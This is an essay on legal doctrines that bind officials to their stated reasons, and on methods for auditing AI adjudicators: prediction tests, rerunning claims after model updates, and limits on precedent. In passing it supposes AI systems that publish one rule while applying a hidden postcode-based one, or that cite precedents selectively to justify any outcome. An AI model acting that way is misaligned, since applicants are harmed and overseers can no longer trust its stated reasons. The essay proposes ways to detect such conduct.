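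Logicians have worked out a precise way to treat published reasons as commitments that bind later rulings. Let *P* be the set of facts in a case that favour the applicant, and let *R* be the facts that the tribunal gives as its reason for refusing. The refusal establishes that *R* outweighs *P*, written *R* > *P*. If a later case contains all of *R* and no favourable facts beyond those in *P*, the tribunal must refuse again. If the later case contains a new favourable fact, the tribunal may distinguish it.

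For example, a woman with a child applies for a housing allowance. Her income is irregular and she has a relative who could house her. The tribunal refuses and gives only her income as the reason, which commits it to treating irregular income as outweighing the fact that an applicant has a child ({irregular income} > {child}). The next applicant also has an irregular income and a child, but no relative who could house him. The tribunal must refuse him too. If it had relied on both the income and the relative in the first case, it could have granted his claim. A third applicant has an irregular income, a child and a letter from her employer guaranteeing her hours. The tribunal can decide her claim either way, because the first ruling did not weigh such a letter against irregular income.

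A program can search thousands of rulings for conflicts of this kind, but someone first has to turn each case into a list of facts. If an LLM made these lists, it could hide a conflict by leaving out a fact or inventing one.

### How the law holds officials to their reasons

Binding precedent is the strictest way to enforce a commitment. A lower court must follow the reasons a higher court needed to reach its result, even if the lower court disagrees with them. Agencies have more freedom because voters and ministers expect them to change policy.

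The leading American case on such changes is the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The commission had long indicated that it would not act against a single passing swear word on television. It changed its position in 2004, after the singer Bono swore at the Golden Globe awards, and later applied the new policy to remarks by Cher and Nicole Richie on Fox. An appeals court wanted the commission to explain why its old reasons no longer held and why the new policy was at least as good.

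The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. An agency must show that it knows it is changing its position, and it must have good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove that they are better than the old ones. It has to explain more if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. The commission passed this test because it had openly declared its earlier rulings "no longer good law". (In 2012 the Court set the findings against Fox aside anyway, because the broadcaster had no fair notice of the new policy when the programmes aired.)

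Two recent cases show when an agency must explain a change of position more fully. The Department of Labor had found that paying foreign farmworkers less than the average wage would depress Americans' pay, but it later lowered their minimum pay anyway. RFD-TV's *Federal Court Invalidates New H-2A Wage Methodology* reports that a court rejected the new method because the department had not adequately explained how it would protect American workers. In the other case, over clean energy tax credits, taxpayers had arranged projects, financing and contracts around settled guidance before the government withdrew it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Agency Policy Reversals Need Clear Explanation* (2026). In a passage quoted by the blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026), the court found that the agency had invited this reliance by repeatedly restating its earlier approach, and had not justified the change.

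An agency can avoid the doctrine by never committing itself. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, makers of flavoured e-cigarettes complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told them it required no particular kind of study, then refused their applications for lack of one. The Supreme Court (2025) found that the FDA had not changed its position on this point, because its guidance was so noncommittal that the justices could hardly find a specific commitment in it. The FDA had also told applicants that their marketing plans were important, then decided not to evaluate them. It did not contest in the Supreme Court that this was an error, and the justices sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the error was harmless.

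English and EU courts protect "legitimate expectations", and sometimes do more than require an explanation. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a severely disabled woman that she could live in a particular home for as long as she chose, then decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise because the authority had not justified breaking it. In *Mulder* (1988), a Dutch farmer had agreed to stop selling milk for five years in return for a payment under a European scheme. When he tried to start again, new rules gave him no quota because he had produced nothing in the year used to set quotas. The European Court of Justice held the rules invalid to the extent that they excluded farmers like him. Both legal systems require a clear assurance, so a vague one offers as little protection as the FDA's guidance did.

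The English case of *Lumba* (2011) comes closest to the problem of unfaithful reasons. The Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners who were awaiting deportation. For more than two years, officials secretly followed another policy and detained almost all of them. The UK Supreme Court held that the detention was unlawful, because a public body must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. An AI that publishes a rule about income but treats people from one postcode more harshly does something similar, but no official chose the hidden rule and no memo records it.

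### Testing whether an AI keeps to its reasons

A model has no memory of its past rulings unless someone puts them in its input or trains it on them, so holding an AI to its reasons requires that extra step. Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judges and AI models nonetheless have much in common. Both extend patterns to new cases, judges from earlier cases and models from their training data. When several extensions fit equally well, both need values or principles to choose between them. Researchers who work on alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values, accordingly train models on written principles and examples of decided cases.

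The comparison helps to explain why publication matters. A lawyer can quote a precedent against a judge, but nobody can quote a pattern in training data against a model. A published ruling gives outsiders both a rule and an example of its application. But giving a model its past rulings may not make it follow them, since Katz and Zamir found that precedents had little effect on models' decisions. An agency should therefore test whether the AI follows its published reasons:

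1. An independent person extracts the rule from a published ruling and writes it down before seeing any new cases.
2. Testers collect new cases that the rule covers, including some in which it leads to an unusual result.
3. A reader predicts the outcomes from the case files and the relevant law. A second, equally qualified reader also gets the ruling and the extracted rule.
4. The AI decides the cases without seeing the predictions.
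5. Testers compare both sets of predictions with the AI's decisions.

The first reader provides the baseline, much as in Mayne and colleagues' study of models' explanations.

Suppose an AI refuses a housing allowance because the applicant's income fell more than 30% below its average in two of the last six months. Testers then collect 200 new claims, of which the AI grants 140, so always predicting "granted" would be right 140 times. A reader who hasn't seen the ruling predicts 150 outcomes correctly, and a reader who has seen it predicts 180. Seeing the ruling therefore removes 30 of the first reader's 50 errors, or 60%.

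If 14 of the remaining 20 errors come from a postcode with only 25 of the 200 claims, the AI departed from its rule in 56% of that postcode's cases and about 3% of the others. An inspector would then have good reason to rerun those files with a different postcode.

### When agreement means little

Suppose the only reason given in the ruling was that the applicant's income was "not reliable enough in all the circumstances". A reader has to use her own idea of reliable income. She and the AI will probably agree on easy claims, such as one from a nurse with a permanent job, so they may agree often even though she learned nothing from the ruling.

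| Ruling and claims | Right without the ruling | Right with the ruling | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rule, mixed claims | 150 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 60% |
| Vague rule, mixed claims | 150 of 200 | 152 of 200 | 4% |
| Vague rule, easy claims | 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 | 0% |

An agency could truthfully advertise the last row as 95% agreement with its published reasons. It could report an even higher figure by asking readers, once they knew each outcome, whether it was consistent with the ruling, because almost any outcome is consistent with "all the circumstances". Readers therefore have to predict each outcome before they see it.

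A very narrow rule can also score well. If the AI writes that it refuses irregular incomes "from seasonal work at a single fairground", readers may correctly predict every case the rule covers, but it may cover only three. Testers should report both the score and how many of the agency's cases each rule covers.

Even a specific rule leaves some hard cases. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested 13 LLMs on cases where a rule's wording and purpose can conflict. In one, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A well-behaved guide dog breaks the wording but not the purpose, while a badly behaved monkey breaks the purpose but not the wording. The models' judgments closely tracked people's, including on cases the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended. This suggests that human readers can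 often predict how an AI will apply a published rule. But some models' answers varied much less than people's, so testers should use several readers for hard cases.

A good score still doesn't show that the published reason influenced the later rulings. The AI may already have been applying the same rule, or following the statute. Testers can check by giving it two versions of the earlier ruling, with the same facts and outcome but different reasons. Say the AI refuses 70 of 100 claims with irregular incomes after reading that the first applicant lost because of her irregular income. If it refuses 69 after reading that she lost because her form was late, the published reason made little difference, but if it refuses only 40, the reason matters. Consistency may be enough for applicants either way, since they can rely on the published rule as long as the AI keeps to it.

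### When the model changes

An AI that passes the test this year may fail it next year if the vendor replaces or retrains the model, because the new version may interpret the same rule differently. Nunes and colleagues found significant differences between models in how much weight they gave to a rule's wording and its purpose. Making a model reason for longer had no detectable effect in most cases, but it moved GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 towards purpose. An agency using one of those two models could therefore change its policy on guide dogs by changing how long the model reasons.

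The reasoning in *Fox* applies poorly when a software update alters the outcomes. The Court accepted a conscious change of policy as enough to show that an agency believes its new policy is better, but an agency may not notice a change caused by an update, let alone believe it is an improvement.

A recent immigration case shows how a court may respond when nobody made the decision. For more than six months, the US government defended its new policies on arrests at immigration courthouses as a deliberate choice. It then revealed that the policies did not cover immigration courthouses, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Restores Immigration Courthouse Arrest Limits*. The agencies had removed the old limits without replacing them. The judge called this "a complete lack of decisionmaking" and restored the earlier guidance in June 2026. Davis Vanguard's *Federal Judge Strikes Down Trump Administration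 Immigration Courthouse Arrest Policy Nationwide* (2026) reports that officials had previously warned that such arrests could deter people from attending their hearings.

The Supreme Court has treated the abandonment of a long-standing practice as a change of position, so an agency that buys new software may be changing its position even if it says its policy is the same. The agency could cite *HMO Louisiana* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), in which an insurer had asked for a different calculation of its quality rating and later wanted the old one back. The court rejected the insurer's claim that the government had not explained a change of position. As Notice & Comment explains, the court held that the doctrine does not apply when an agency keeps its policy and simply accommodates a request. Applicants, however, don't ask the agency for a new model.

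Before the agency switches models, it can rerun 1,000 old claims on both versions to check whether the new one decides them differently. Suppose the old model departs from the original outcome in 20 claims because of ordinary randomness, and the new model does so in 90. The agency then has roughly 70 changes to account for. It can keep the old model, correct the new one, or adopt the changes openly and explain why they make better housing policy. The vendor's retirement of the old version would explain the switch, but it wouldn't justify taking away a family's allowance.

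### Too many precedents

Commitments can also weaken as they accumulate. An AI that decides 50,000 claims a year and departs from its own rules in only 2% of them issues 1,000 rulings that break those rules. A search tool can find five of these to support almost any argument, and an LLM can cite them accurately. Every citation would pass a verification check, even if the other 49,000 rulings supported the opposite conclusion.

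In the logicians' terms, the collection would contain both *R* > *P* and *P* > *R*. The AI could then justify either granting or refusing the same claim by choosing which ruling to follow. Human judges face this problem too, but they write far fewer opinions, and their colleagues and law professors may notice a contradiction.

An agency can make it harder for an AI adjudicator to cite precedents selectively by making only a few hundred reviewed rulings binding, much as China's highest court selects its Guiding Cases. It should also require the AI to report the outcomes of all the closest past cases, not only the ones it cites. If 46 of the 50 most similar applicants won, a refusal that cites the other four needs a good explanation. Someone independent has to define "similar", because an AI that chose the definition could still select the precedents that support its ruling.

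### When precedent replaces the founding text

An AI that permanently interprets a founding text faces a further danger, because its own reasons may gradually take the place of the text.

This happens with human courts. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches" of "persons, houses, papers, and effects". In a 1967 case about a bugged telephone booth, one justice proposed asking whether a person had an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Courts adopted his test, and for decades they argued more about expectations of privacy than about the amendment's own words. In a 2012 case about a tracking device that police had attached to a car, the Supreme Court returned to the older idea that the government may not intrude on someone's property to search it.

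An AI could go further in small steps. It first rules that police may not open sealed letters, because people expect them to be private. It then allows police to read public posts, because nobody expects those to be private. Later the government announces that it reads all text messages, and the AI allows this too, because after the announcement nobody expects them to be private. Each ruling follows from the reason given in the previous one, so the AI would do well on the prediction test. Yet it would have approved the kind of search that the charter's drafters probably meant to forbid.

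To detect this, the charter's guardians could keep a copy of the interpreter that has never seen its rulings and give both versions the same 200 disputes every year. If they disagree on 10 disputes in the first year and 60 in the twentieth, the rulings have moved a long way from the copy's reading of the text alone. The reloaded AGI in Forethought's proposal could serve as the copy if it read the charter without the later rulings. Some of the gap would be harmless, since someone has to work out how an old charter applies to things it doesn't mention, such as text messages. People would still need to read the 60 disputes to tell which rulings add useful detail and which amend the charter.

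They would also have to decide whether the text or the precedents take priority when the two conflict. Justice Clarence Thomas has argued that the US Supreme Court should not follow precedents that are demonstrably wrong about the law, however old they are. That position suits an interpreter with no power to amend the text, but it also gives the interpreter a respectable way to escape any commitment by announcing that its earlier reading was wrong. A sensible rule would require the interpreter to acknowledge each departure from precedent, as *Fox* requires, and to show which words of the charter make the departure necessary. The guardians could then count the departures and check whether they tend to favour the same side, such as the government that runs the interpreter's computers.
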